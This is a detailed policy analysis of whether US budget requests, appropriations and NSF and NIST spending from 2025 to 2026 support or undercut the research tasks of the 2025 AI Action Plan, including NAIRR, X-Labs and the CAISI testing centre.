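# Do US science-funding cuts undercut the research goals of the 2025 AI Action Plan?

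## What the plan asks for, what the budgets proposed and what Congress enacted

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan lists over 90 federal policy actions on artificial intelligence (AI), grouped into innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Some actions are research tasks, and much of this work falls to two science agencies. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main federal funder of non-medical basic research at universities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and technical standards.

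In May 2025, less than three months before the plan came out, the administration asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by 57% and NIST's by 28%. In April 2026 it asked for cuts of about the same size. Critics say this defeats the plan, because the agencies cannot take on new research while losing so much money. Supporters answer that the requests protected AI, that private money for AI is plentiful, and that the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, is doing the work. Congress rejected nearly all of the first cuts and has not yet decided on the second.

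### The research tasks

The plan's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), part of a database of AI laws and policies, names an agency for most of the research tasks but not for all of them:

- Basic AI research: the government should "prioritize investment" in theory and experiments that could lead to new kinds of AI. The plan names no agency.
- A new national strategy for AI research and development: the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy leads.
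- The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot that gives researchers computing power, data and models: NSF runs it, and is to bring in more private computing and prepare a permanent operation.
- Testbeds, where researchers can try out AI systems in secure, real-world settings: the Department of Energy and NSF.
- The science of measuring and evaluating AI models: NIST, the Department of Energy, NSF and other science agencies. NIST's AI testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026), also helps to write evaluation guidelines for the rest of government.
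- Interpretability, meaning research into why an AI system produces the outputs it does, together with control and resistance to attack: the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, leads, and CAISI and NSF collaborate.
- Automated laboratories for fields such as chemistry, biology and materials science: NSF, the Department of Energy and NIST.
- Focused research organisations, which are independent teams with a single scientific goal: the government should support them through long-term agreements. The plan names no agency.

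NSF has a part in five of these eight tasks, and NIST or CAISI in three. The plan is an executive-branch document that lists "recommended policy actions" and appropriates no money for them, so each agency has to pay for its share out of whatever budget Congress gives it.

### Requests, appropriations and obligations

Federal funding has three stages. The president sends Congress a budget request, which has no legal force. Congress then passes an appropriation, a law that sets what an agency may spend in a fiscal year (FY2026 ran from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026). The agency then makes obligations, which are legal commitments such as grant awards. If Congress hasn't passed an appropriation by the start of the fiscal year, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies funded at their existing level.

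An agency can end up with less money than Congress appropriated. For FY2025, Congress gave NSF $234 million for large construction projects and labelled it emergency funding. President Trump decided that the money met no emergency need and cancelled it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). That left NSF with $8.83 billion of its $9.06 billion appropriation.

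The charge that "the cuts" undercut the plan can therefore mean that the requests conflict with it, that the enacted budgets do, or that actual spending does. People on both sides switch between these meanings. Budget documents are good evidence of what was requested and enacted, but they provide little evidence of actual spending, because an agency can be slow to commit the money it has.

### What the administration requested and what Congress did

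The table's NSF figures come from the Congressional Research Service and from NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). Most of the NIST figures come from two briefings, both titled *NIST Budget Update*, that NIST officials Gates and Szakal gave in March and June 2026. Earmarks, which are sums that members of Congress direct to particular outside projects, distort NIST's total so much that it needs a second column.

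| $ millions | NSF | NIST, total | NIST, without earmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 enacted | 9,060 | 1,460 | 1,157 |
| FY2025 enacted | 9,060 | 1,157 | 1,157 |
| FY2026 request | 3,903 | 832 | 832 |
| FY2026 enacted | 8,750 | 1,847 | 1,184 |
| FY2027 request | 3,963 | 854 | 854 |
| FY2027 House bill | about 7,000 | 1,300 | 1,025 |
| FY2027 Senate draft | 8,800 | 1,100 | no breakdown |

For FY2026, the president requested a 57% cut to NSF's budget, but Congress enacted a 3.4% cut. The FY2027 request is within 2% of the FY2026 request that Congress had just rejected. It also includes a separate $900 million for an Antarctic research ship, which the table leaves out because it would not fund research grants.

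The administration wrote the FY2026 request before it published the AI Action Plan, so timing could explain the mismatch between them. NSF sent its FY2027 request to Congress on 3 April 2026, more than eight months after the plan, and cited the plan in it, so timing cannot explain the mismatch in that request.

Critics quote a proposed FY2026 cut to NIST of $325 million and roughly 500 jobs. Of this, $175 million would have come from ending the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centres that advise small manufacturers. The other $150 million would have come from NIST's laboratory research, which includes measurement science for AI. Congress kept the manufacturing programme and cut laboratory research by only $13 million, to $844 million. NIST's enacted total rose 60%, but $663 million of it is earmarks. Without them, the budget grew by 2.3%, according to the American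 Institute of Physics (AIP).

*Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee background paper for a hearing, puts the requested FY2027 cut to NIST at 53.8%. Two-thirds of that comes from removing one-off earmarks, and with earmarks excluded the cut is about 28%. The House bill would give NIST more than the president requested, but the extra money goes to the manufacturing programme and new earmarks. For laboratory research, the part of NIST that the AI plan relies on most, the House has so far proposed $725.4 million, slightly less than the president's request of $729.2 million.

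House appropriators backed a 20% cut to NSF, while the Senate committee's draft of 12 November 2026 contains a modest increase (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). Neither proposal is law, and agencies are running on a stopgap funding measure that the House cleared on 1 September (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*) and that expires on 11 December.

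The latest news suggests a further wait for the FY2027 figures. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Appropriations Committee, as saying in November that colleagues were talking only about another stopgap, until February or March. By early December, senators of both parties sounded hopeful about a deal to keep the government open, according to *US lawmakers hopeful about avoiding government shutdown before Dec 11 deadline* (2026), a Reuters report carried in The Jerusalem Post. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November midterm elections, so a stopgap into February or March would leave the FY2027 figures to a Democratic-controlled Congress, which probably makes a 20% cut to NSF less likely.

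### How the administration justified the cuts

NSF's FY2026 and FY2027 requests both describe "a strategic alignment of resources in a constrained fiscal environment". The agency says that with less money, it will concentrate on the technologies that matter most to the country, and it names AI and quantum information science as its two "Frontier Initiatives". Other fields would lose funding as a result. The FY2027 request would close the directorate (NSF's word for a division by field) that funds the social, behavioural and economic sciences.

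The White House gave a political reason for the NIST cut. Its budget said the money had supported a "radical climate agenda" and "environmental alarmism", as quoted in Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025). The trade outlet MeriTalk traced the complaint to NIST awards for developing teaching curricula. But NIST (2025), in its detailed submission to Congress, listed the manufacturing programme as $175 million of the savings, so climate curricula cannot explain more than half of the cut.

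A third argument is about efficiency. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was the only witness listed for the House Science Committee's July 2026 hearing on the FY2027 request. The committee's paper for that hearing traces the administration's slogan of a "Golden Age" of science to a letter Trump sent Kratsios in March 2025. The priorities it lists include "multiplying the return on taxpayer investment in R&D" and American leadership in technologies such as AI. NSF's request proposes some measures in this spirit, including fast grants, payments tied to milestones, and "golden tickets" for bolder bets on novel ideas.

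Some of these ideas may well be good, but under the smaller budget NSF expected to make only 2,100 research grants in FY2027, against 5,800 under its FY2025 plan, and to fund 7% of research proposals instead of 18%. The average grant would be about 14% larger per year. To keep total research output the same, each grant would have to produce well over twice as much as before. NSF was not short of good proposals when it had more money. According to the committee's paper, NSF's director told Congress in 2021 that the agency was funding only half of what it could.

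### Whether the requests protected AI

The best evidence for the supporters' defence is a table in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of NSF's FY2026 request. It shows AI funding rising from $635.65 million to $655.23 million while NSF's total budget falls by more than half, which would have raised AI's share of that budget from 7.0% to 16.8%.

The breakdown by directorate shows where the rise came from. The totals used here for the cuts and shares are the Congressional Research Service's.

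| Directorate | Change in total budget | AI, FY2024 plan ($m) | AI, FY2026 request ($m) | AI share of directorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | -65% | 342.18 | 284.54 | 35% to 82% |
| Engineering | -75% | 77.80 | 83.19 | 11% to 45% |
| Mathematics and physics | -67% | 73.07 | 90.07 | 5% to 17% |
| Technology and partnerships | -43% | 72.23 | 72.23 | 12% to 21% |
| Education | -75% | 35.00 | 35.00 | 3% to 12% |
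| Biology | -72% | 20.00 | 50.00 | 3% to 22% |
| Social sciences | -68% | 12.42 | 15.00 | 4% to 16% |
| Geosciences | -45% | 1.95 | 24.20 | under 1% to 3% |

The defence is true but incomplete. AI was plainly a priority, since five directorates that faced cuts of 45% to 75% would have spent more on it than before, and two would have spent the same.

There are three problems with relying on it, though. One is the effect on the computing directorate, which funds more AI research than the rest of NSF combined. Its AI funding would have fallen by 17%, while its funding for everything else, from algorithms to networking, would have dropped roughly 90%, from about $647 million to about $62 million. It is hard to believe that AI research at universities would be unharmed, since the same departments and often the same people do both.

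The choice of base year also matters. The table compares the "FY 2026 Request" with the "FY 2024 Current Plan" and leaves the FY2025 column blank. NSF reported in its FY2027 request that it had planned to spend $965.18 million on AI in FY2025. The FY2027 request for AI is $655.23 million, the same amount as in the FY2026 request, and NSF itself lists this as a 32% cut from the FY2025 plan. The claim that AI was spared is therefore true for FY2026 only when measured against FY2024, and it is false for FY2027.

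The third problem is that NSF's AI figures may overlap with other topics, as the agency notes. A biology project that uses machine learning might count as biology one year and AI the next. Such relabelling may account for some of the jump to $965 million and some of the protected increases in shrinking directorates, but the tables don't show how much.

The budget requests for NIST became more favourable to AI between FY2026 and FY2027. In its FY2026 submission, the agency wrote "No increases requested", for AI or anything else. For FY2027, the administration requested $73 million for NIST's AI work, up from $56 million, and cited the AI Action Plan as the reason. Nearly all of the increase would go to CAISI. The same request would cut NIST's quantum and biotechnology research.

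### Korpan's charge

The best-known version of the criticism came within days of the plan. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), a collection of short comments, Raj Korpan wrote that the administration was "gutting the very agency it relies on", meaning NSF. Korpan listed the plan's demands on NSF, including new research labs, a larger NAIRR, testbeds and work on interpretable AI. Korpan contrasted these with more than 1,600 cancelled grants, staff dismissals and billions of dollars that Korpan said the administration was withholding illegally.

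Korpan is right that the plan relies on NSF, but the comment somewhat overstates NSF's role. DARPA leads the interpretability programme, and NSF shares the automated laboratories with two other agencies. Korpan's evidence that NSF is being gutted concerns grants and staff, so it bears on the claim about actual spending and needs checking against NSF's grant records. It seems fair to say that the budget requests would have gutted NSF, but the FY2026 budget that Congress enacted six months later did not.

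In the same collection, Chinasa Okolo argued that AI competitiveness depends on training researchers at graduate level, and that a much smaller NSF would work against this. NSF's later estimates back this up. The FY2027 request would support about 13,000 graduate students, down from 40,200. The supply of people able to do AI research can therefore shrink even if the AI budget line stays flat.

### Why Congress refused

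Both parties were responsible for the refusal, since Republicans controlled both chambers when Congress passed the FY2026 budget in January 2026 and a spending bill normally needs Democratic votes to pass the Senate. The appropriators cited economic competition. The office of Senator Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, wrote in a summary that the bill "bolsters U.S. competitiveness by driving cutting-edge research", according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*.

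There is little evidence that the AI Action Plan changed appropriators' minds. The Senate committee had approved $9.0 billion for NSF on 17 July 2025, six days before the plan was published. Appropriators were defending federal science in general, including agencies with no particular role in AI. According to a comparison by the American Geophysical Union, AGU (2026), the administration proposed cutting the US Geological Survey by 38.5% and Congress cut it by 2%. The administration also proposed a 35% cut to the environmental health institute at the National Institutes of Health, which Congress did not cut at all.

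Congress also disagreed with the administration about concentrating money in a few fields. It told NSF to fund all its research directorates equitably and capped the cut to any one of them at 5%. COSSA, an association of social science groups, welcomed the provision in its *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). Because Congress appropriates by broad account, it sets no AI figure for NSF, and the agency largely decides how much of its $8.75 billion goes to AI. A 2022 law authorised up to $17.8 billion for NSF in FY2026, about twice what Congress provided.

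By November 2026, AI had become one of the stated reasons for funding the agencies. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary from the committee's Republicans, justifies $8.8 billion for NSF and $1.1 billion for NIST as a way to keep the country "at the forefront" of fields including AI. The administration has the same goal, but the president's party in the Senate wants to spend more than twice as much on NSF to reach it.

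## What NSF grant records show

NSF did not award all the research money Congress gave it for FY2026. Its appropriation fell 3.4% from the year before, but its research obligations fell about 23%, from $8.3 billion to $6.4 billion. It made 10,937 awards in FY2024, 8,647 in FY2025 and 6,218 in FY2026. These counts come from Grant Witness, a project that tracks federal science grants, and appear in AIP's *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026).

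The FY2025 drop partly reflects how NSF pays for grants. The agency can fund a multi-year grant in yearly instalments or all at once, and paying all at once means that a year's budget covers fewer grants. In FY2025 NSF cut its new instalment grants from 2,600 to 1,100 and paid off some older ones early, according to Briefly's *Total NSF, NIH Funding Didn't Plunge in Fiscal 2025*, summarizing an analysis by the journal Science. Total spending stayed close to its FY2024 level. An anonymous NSF employee told Science that the agency wanted fewer future commitments in case Trump's proposed FY2026 cut went through. If that is right, the proposal changed how NSF funded grants months before Congress rejected it.

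Up-front payment cannot explain the FY2026 decline, because total dollars fell along with the number of awards. If anything, paying off old grants early should have left NSF with more money for new ones.

The yearly totals are more reliable than the often-quoted monthly curves. Grant Witness' *Updates to NSF Funding Curves* (2026) corrected a false spike in geosciences funding, which had appeared because the project's data placed all of one large research centre's money in April instead of splitting it between December and April. But a separate tracker also shows a slowdown. Good Science Project's *US science agencies have money; can they spend it?* found in July 2026 that NSF was making new awards roughly 70% more slowly than usual.

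Korpan cited more than 1,600 cancelled grants as evidence that the administration was "gutting" NSF. Michigan Public (2025) reported that NSF ended over a thousand grants in April 2025 and announced another 344 terminations on 2 May, saying they "were not aligned with agency priorities". The cancellations hurt particular researchers, but total grant spending held up that year. Korpan's description therefore fits FY2026 better than the year in which Korpan wrote it.

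### Computing and AI awards

The Association of American Universities (AAU), which represents large research universities, used the Grant Witness data to compare NSF's directorates partway through FY2026. The table's figures come from Agarwal (2026), *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery*.

| Directorate | Awards by 5 July 2026 | Average by that date, FY2021–24 | Change |
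|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 474 | 838 | -43% |
| Mathematics and physics | 550 | 1,350 | -59% |
| Social sciences | 38 | 357 | -89% |
| Education | 45 | 500 | -91% |
| All of NSF | 2,179 | 5,865 | -63% |

Computing grants fell sharply, but less than grants in the rest of NSF, which is consistent with the administration's statement that AI is a priority. The July figures are also worse than the full-year figures. NSF made about 4,000 awards between early July and the end of September, which narrowed its shortfall from 63% below the FY2021–24 average to 45% below. Computing's shortfall probably narrowed too.

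These counts don't separate AI from other computing research, and they leave out AI projects in biology, engineering and other fields. They also give a $200,000 project the same weight as a $20 million institute, which matters because NSF has put some of its AI money into very large awards. NSF announced $100 million for five AI institutes within a week of the AI Action Plan. After the plan came out, Brian Stone, the chief of staff who has been running NSF, also promised new AI research institutes, testbeds, a partnership on language models for science and the next phase of NAIRR (Stone, *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone*). Total AI spending could therefore have held up better than the number of computing awards. But the fall in awards is a fairly direct measure of the decline in the number of research groups with NSF support.

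### Why NSF spent less

Some of the delay had ordinary causes. The government shut down for 43 days in late 2025, and the White House released NSF's budget late, according to Garisto (2026) in *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities*. NSF has also lost roughly a third of its staff since January 2025, according to Widder (2026) in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*.

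Other delays look more deliberate. On 9 April 2026, NSF put a hold on new awards to Duke, Harvard, Princeton and Yale. Garisto found 33 proposals from these universities and their collaborators that had been in the grants office for an average of 91 days, when the office normally needs ten. The White House denied acting against the four universities. NSF removed the hold notice for three of them on 28 May. By then, the four had gone a year with only 13 new grants, compared with 218 in 2024.

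None of this accounts for a shortfall of over $1 billion. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) also started slowly but still spent its entire budget for outside research, around $34 billion. Noam Ross, a co-founder of Grant Witness, told AIP that the contrast shows the importance of the restraints Congress writes into spending bills.

NSF has said that it deliberately held money back. NSF spokesperson Mike England told the New York Times that the money was for priorities "aligned with broader administration initiatives", AIP reported.

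### The carryover and the Grand Research Challenges

Estimates of NSF's carryover, the money it did not obligate in FY2026 and can still use, range from just over $1 billion to $1.7 billion. The highest estimate comes from a document that the White House budget office approved in August, before the fiscal year ended. The New York Times put the amount at $1.4 billion, which would have funded about 1,400 more awards at FY2026's average of about $1 million each.

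NSF has two years to spend its research appropriations, so it need not return the delayed grant money to the Treasury this year (Quinn 2026, *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*). The money is still at some risk, because the White House budget office has previously tried to freeze leftover funds, including 2024 money that NSF research and education programmes were using, according to Scientific American's *White House Launches Another Assault on Science Funding*. Even if the money arrives a year later, a laboratory that lets a postdoctoral researcher go in 2026 cannot easily rehire the same person.

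How NSF will spend the money is less certain. Nature reported that the agency was withholding about $1 billion for the Grand Research Challenges, an initiative of the White House science office that Kratsios leads. In FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biology societies, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, describes reports of a "tax" of up to 30% on each research directorate, which she says would be illegal.

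At a hearing in July 2026, Kratsios told Lofgren that he did not know the details at NSF and spoke instead of the administration's wish to direct spending toward "grand challenges", according to FedScoop. Lofgren and a colleague then wrote to him that the science office meant to spend hundreds of millions of dollars that Congress had not appropriated to it, and asked for a briefing by 14 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026).

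On 10 September Stone announced that NSF would run a series of Grand Research Challenges. *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026) describes them as "thesis-driven bets" on new areas of science and technology, and links them to prizes and payments for reaching set milestones. So NSF has confirmed that the programme exists and that it kept money back for administration priorities. The claim that this money funds the programme rests on press reports. It is probably true, at least in part, but the amount is unknown.

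Stone may not be there to carry it out. AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026) reports that Stone leaves at the end of the year and that Jim O'Neill's nomination as director has stalled in the Senate. Someone not yet named could end up making most of the decisions about the carryover.

### X-Labs and the older directorates

Science magazine's sources suspected that the money was instead destined for a programme called X-Labs. NSF launched it in May 2026 and promised $1.5 billion over ten years for independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs. A team first gets up to $1.5 million to plan and can then receive up to $50 million a year, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site. NSF pays teams as they reach agreed milestones, using flexible contracts that fall outside the rules for ordinary grants.

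The first two topics were scientific instruments and quantum hardware. NSF added three more in September: AI for physical systems, computing at the limits of physics, and "From Sequence to Function". It later renamed the AI topic "Super Intelligence for Physical Systems", in line with the administration's new term for AI.

X-Labs is too small to explain the whole carryover. Its $1.5 billion, spread evenly over a decade, is $150 million a year, about a tenth of the New York Times estimate. But NSF could commit several years' money at the start, and it told applicants to expect "significant investment in 2026".

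The clearest evidence of a shift comes from NSF's spending plan. Congress gave the agency's main research account exactly the same amount in FY2026 as in FY2024, $7,176.5 million, so any change within it reflects how NSF chose to divide the money. Widder (2026), in *TIP Was Sold as an Addition*, compared the two years. The Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP), which runs X-Labs, grew from $618 million to $901 million. The six older research directorates together lost $860 million, or 16%:

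- Social sciences fell by 40%.
- Biology fell by 27%.
- Geosciences fell by 22%, not counting polar research.
- Engineering fell by 17%.
- Computing, and mathematics and physics, each fell by more than 5%. Since the other four all lost more than the average, these two together must have lost less than 16%.

All six older directorates lost more than the 5% that Congress had allowed. Widder is a long-time advocate for NSF and plainly dislikes the change, but is careful with the figures and attributes only about a third of these losses to TIP's gain. Most of the remaining money went to cross-agency programmes, NSF's running costs and polar research.

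Many programme managers learned about this late. For *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say*, Mervis (2026) obtained a memo dated 18 June from a unit in the mathematics and physics directorate. With just over three months of the fiscal year left, the unit's head told staff that their budget was down 30% from about $260 million the year before. The memo also included instructions to withdraw award recommendations already in the queue and not to tell researchers, according to van Deelen (2026).

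### Does the shift serve the plan?

The best defence of X-Labs is that it closely resembles the focused research organisations called for in the AI Action Plan. NSF is doing more in this area than it did before the plan. The September topic on AI for physical systems also fits the plan's support for new uses of AI.

There is also a reasonable scientific case for the model, because some problems need full-time engineers and expensive equipment for years, which a three-year grant to one professor cannot provide. Stone writes that the new organisations will "complement, not replace" universities. In August 2026, NSF also issued 12 calls for proposals for foundational research, worth over $1.5 billion, and it will let some researchers request awards of five years or longer. This is evidence against the charge that NSF has given up on basic science, but the calls came out six weeks before the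 fiscal year ended, so they are better evidence about FY2027 than about the year in which awards fell.

The plan also asks for basic research into new kinds of AI, and X-Labs is a poor fit for that. NSF wants the teams to turn early concepts into "commercially viable platforms" that private investors can take further. Teams also have to state their milestones in advance, which someone with an unconventional idea about learning algorithms usually can't do. Julia Phillips, a former member of the board that oversaw NSF until the administration dismissed it in April 2026, told Mervis that the change showed "a total lack of understanding of how science is done".

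Phillips's judgment is harsh, and it is too early to know whether X-Labs will produce good science. But the plan did not tell NSF to choose between focused organisations and basic research. NSF did so on a nearly flat budget, despite instructions from Congress to spread the money evenly. Its choice helps one of the plan's goals, probably at the expense of another.

### What researchers say they have lost

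Universities and scientific societies make two kinds of argument, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

Some losses have already happened. One university told AAU that its successful NSF proposals now wait an average of 395 days. Another said it had lost excellent faculty to Europe and to industry. NSF told one researcher to expect two grants in spring 2025, but they never arrived, and the researcher had to let go of a senior postdoctoral researcher and a full-time staff member. One cancelled project was developing AI-generated teaching material for young people. AAU's members depend on NSF money and have an incentive to report bad news, and the universities in Agarwal's article are anonymous. Still, their accounts are consistent with the award counts. Physics Today's *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences* (2026) found that by early September NSF had made 31% fewer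 awards in the physical sciences than its average for 2000–24.

Research grants fell, but NSF gave graduate fellowships to a record 2,599 students in 2026, up from 1,500 the year before. This increase weakens the claim that the administration is abandoning the training of scientists, although many more students are paid through their professors' research grants than through fellowships.

The second kind of argument is a forecast. Sally Kornbluth, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says the public will feel the effects of the cuts years from now, when fewer discoveries and fewer trained people reach industry. *Trump's 'Big, Beautiful' Blunder on AI* (Duffy and Elbaum, 2025), by a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and its technologist in residence, applies this argument to AI. It argues that protecting AI budgets is not enough, because AI also depends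 on databases, networks, programming languages and software engineering, none of which counts as "AI" research, and on chemists, biologists and engineers with problems worth solving.

Their best example is deep neural networks. Universities worked on them for decades while many experts dismissed them, and they now underlie nearly all modern AI. A government that funded only the AI approaches popular in the 1990s might well have missed them. The example supports funding a wide range of research, including research that looks unpromising, but it doesn't show how much AI progress the US will lose because computing awards fell by 43% for part of a year.

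### The National AI Research Resource

NAIRR is the part of the plan where NSF's role is clearest. Training and studying large AI models takes more computing power than most universities can buy. The NAIRR pilot gives researchers time on supercomputers and commercial cloud services, along with software and training. NSF intends to set up an operations centre for the permanent version that the plan asks for.

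NAIRR is cheap by the standards of the field. Duffy and Elbaum wrote in 2025 that one supercomputing centre with NAIRR support served thousands of researchers at 200 universities for $10 million a year, while Google had spent an estimated $191 million to train a single model, Gemini Ultra. With a budget like the centre's, academics can test ideas on modest models but can't train anything close to what the leading companies have.

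NSF has continued to expand public computing. In August 2026 it announced a $100 million programme of regional AI hubs, which will work with states, universities and companies to give researchers access to computing and data.

A larger project, a new academic supercomputing facility in Texas, had a setback when Trump cancelled $234 million in FY2025 construction money from the account that was funding it. Senior Senate appropriators called the cancellation illegal, and it was unclear whether NSF could cover the gap from other accounts (Zhang 2025, *Trump defunds NSF construction budget*). The cancellation stood, so any further construction spending that year had to come from earlier appropriations or transfers.

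NAIRR has support in Congress. In June 2026 a House committee voted 29–0 for a bill to put it into law, which would make it harder for a future administration to drop. It is unclear whether the bill would bring more money. Duffy and Elbaum criticised an earlier bill with the same aim, the CREATE AI Act, for relying on voluntary contributions from agencies and companies. NSF's history also gives reason for caution, since Congress provided only about half of what the 2022 law authorised for FY2026.

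## Whether the evaluation and interpretability goals are funded

Much of the plan's work on evaluating AI falls to CAISI, the testing unit inside NIST. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for FY2026, and the administration has asked for $27 million for FY2027, so the requested cuts to NIST would spare it. CAISI still has too little money for all the work it has been assigned, but its worst setbacks in 2026, the loss of two directors and a halt to its public reports, seem to have had causes other than funding. Interpretability is in a weaker position because the NIST and NSF budget tables for AI list no separate amount for it.

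### CAISI's workload and budget

The plan names CAISI in more than a dozen actions, according to the text in AGORA. Its most important job is to test whether frontier models (the most capable AI systems) pose national security risks, such as by helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. CAISI is also meant to look for backdoors in foreign AI systems, check Chinese models for censorship and help write standards for responding to AI incidents.

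Another of its jobs is to compare American AI with that of rival countries. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a set of comments on the plan from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Vivek Chilukuri called the government's weakness at such comparisons "a major gap". He wrote that intelligence agencies usually look abroad, the Commerce Department looks at home, and they rarely combine the results.

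The budget for this work is small. Congress's FY2026 instructions, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, provide at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, including up to $10 million for CAISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

The table compares that amount with the main proposals. The request comes from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, and the two figures for the House bill come from Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

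| CAISI funding | $ millions a year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FY2026 appropriation | up to 10 | Law |
| FY2027 request | 27 | Before Congress |
| House bill to authorise CAISI | 20 | Passed committee in June 2026 |
| Amendment to that bill | 100 | Withdrawn |
| British counterpart | about 80 | Current budget |

The House bill would give CAISI a permanent basis in law and authorise $20 million a year from FY2027 to FY2032. That is less than the administration requested for FY2027, and appropriators could provide less than the authorised amount, as they have done with NSF.

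The bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" for all CAISI would have to do. He proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it and conceded that nobody could yet say how much the centre needs. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but did not want to settle it that day. The committee approved the bill unanimously, along with five others that would give NIST new work, including a programme to track flaws in AI systems and research on the origin of digital content.

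Appropriators have not settled CAISI's FY2027 budget either. The June briefing by Gates and Szakal gives a House figure for NIST's laboratories but none for CAISI. The House total for the laboratories is slightly below the president's, so funding the whole CAISI increase would require cutting other laboratory research at least as deeply as the president proposed. While agencies run on stopgap funding, CAISI has to plan around roughly its FY2026 budget.

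AI policy groups want Congress to go further. In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation organised a letter asking House appropriators for more money for NIST and CAISI, without naming an amount (ARI 2026). The 25 other signatories ranged from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund to the software company Workday. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to ABC News. One reason may be that large developers may well prefer one federal tester to many state rules. Obernolte and a Democratic colleague, Lori Trahan, have drafted a framework that would make CAISI permanent and limit state AI laws.

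### What the extra money would buy

NIST would spend about $11 million of the $16 million increase on rapid testing of American and foreign models. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations, with the stated aim of promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". Gates and Szakal put CAISI's new total at $28 million, apparently because they count another $1 million that NIST requested to cover inflation across its AI work.

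The increase would also add 34 posts, a big expansion given that NIST had 93 posts for all its AI work in FY2026, only some of them at CAISI. The new staff would include five AI evaluation scientists, five AI research scientists and two specialists in offensive cybersecurity. Pay and benefits would take just under a third of the increase in the first year, and most of the rest would go to contracts, equipment and other running costs.

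Hiring may be hard even with the money. NIST budgeted $169,279 a year for the most senior of the new scientists, far below what leading AI companies pay people with the same skills. The conservative American Enterprise Institute's article *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published within a week of the plan's release, questioned whether agencies had enough technically skilled staff to carry out the plan.

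NIST's target for CAISI is eight published reports on frontier models in FY2027 with the increase, or four without it. From FY2029 the targets rise to 12 and five. These are modest numbers, since American and Chinese companies release far more than eight notable models a year. But the number of reports is a crude measure of CAISI's value. It leaves out confidential tests that lead companies to fix dangerous flaws before release, and it counts a report on a minor model the same as one on the world's most capable model.

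### Problems that money does not explain

CAISI's new director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. Arvind Raman, whom the Senate confirmed in May to lead all of NIST, is now also CAISI's acting director. CAISI also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

A small budget is a poor explanation for a complete halt in publication, though it could explain a slow pace. NIST expected to publish four reports a year without new money. Leadership turnover or a decision to keep results private may have contributed. The reason remains unclear because the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI.

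NIST's FY2025 spending also suggests that money was not the only constraint. NIST obligated $38.2 million of its $51.0 million for AI that year, or 75%, compared with 97% of its money for quantum research and 98% for biotechnology. The AI figure covers much more than CAISI, which may have spent its full share. Still, an agency that leaves a quarter of its AI money unspent has trouble hiring, contracting or getting approval to spend, and a larger appropriation alone would not fix any of those problems. NIST planned to catch up by obligating $70 million in FY2026, $14 million more than that year's appropriation.

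The newest concern is CAISI's independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISI staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, said the hope was for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy on such powerful technology. Others think a centre closer to the president might gain influence and perhaps a bigger budget.

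Both views could be right. Closer ties to the White House might help CAISI get its $27 million, and the government could still benefit from tests that stay secret. But outside researchers can't check or build on results they never see, and the plan calls for an "evaluations ecosystem" that includes them. The halt also affects the plan's task of evaluating Chinese models. Michael Depp, another CNAS commentator, had welcomed that task as "a great first step" because he wanted the evaluations to be public. However, the plan only requires CAISI to publish them "as appropriate", so officials can withhold them without departing from its wording.

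### Guidelines, measurement, meetings and testbeds

NIST also has to write evaluation guidelines for other agencies and help develop the science of measuring AI. In a March briefing, NIST (2026) said its AI work is based mainly in CAISI and its Information Technology Laboratory.

NIST spends about $45 million a year on AI work outside CAISI, and the FY2027 request would keep that roughly level, with a small allowance for inflation. NIST says the new money would fund model testing and published evaluations, but doesn't mention guidelines for agencies or the AI measurement work outside CAISI. The administration therefore wants to protect these last two tasks but not expand them. The request would also cut NIST's exploratory measurement research from $25.4 million to $20 million, which could lead to fewer new methods that AI evaluators might later use.

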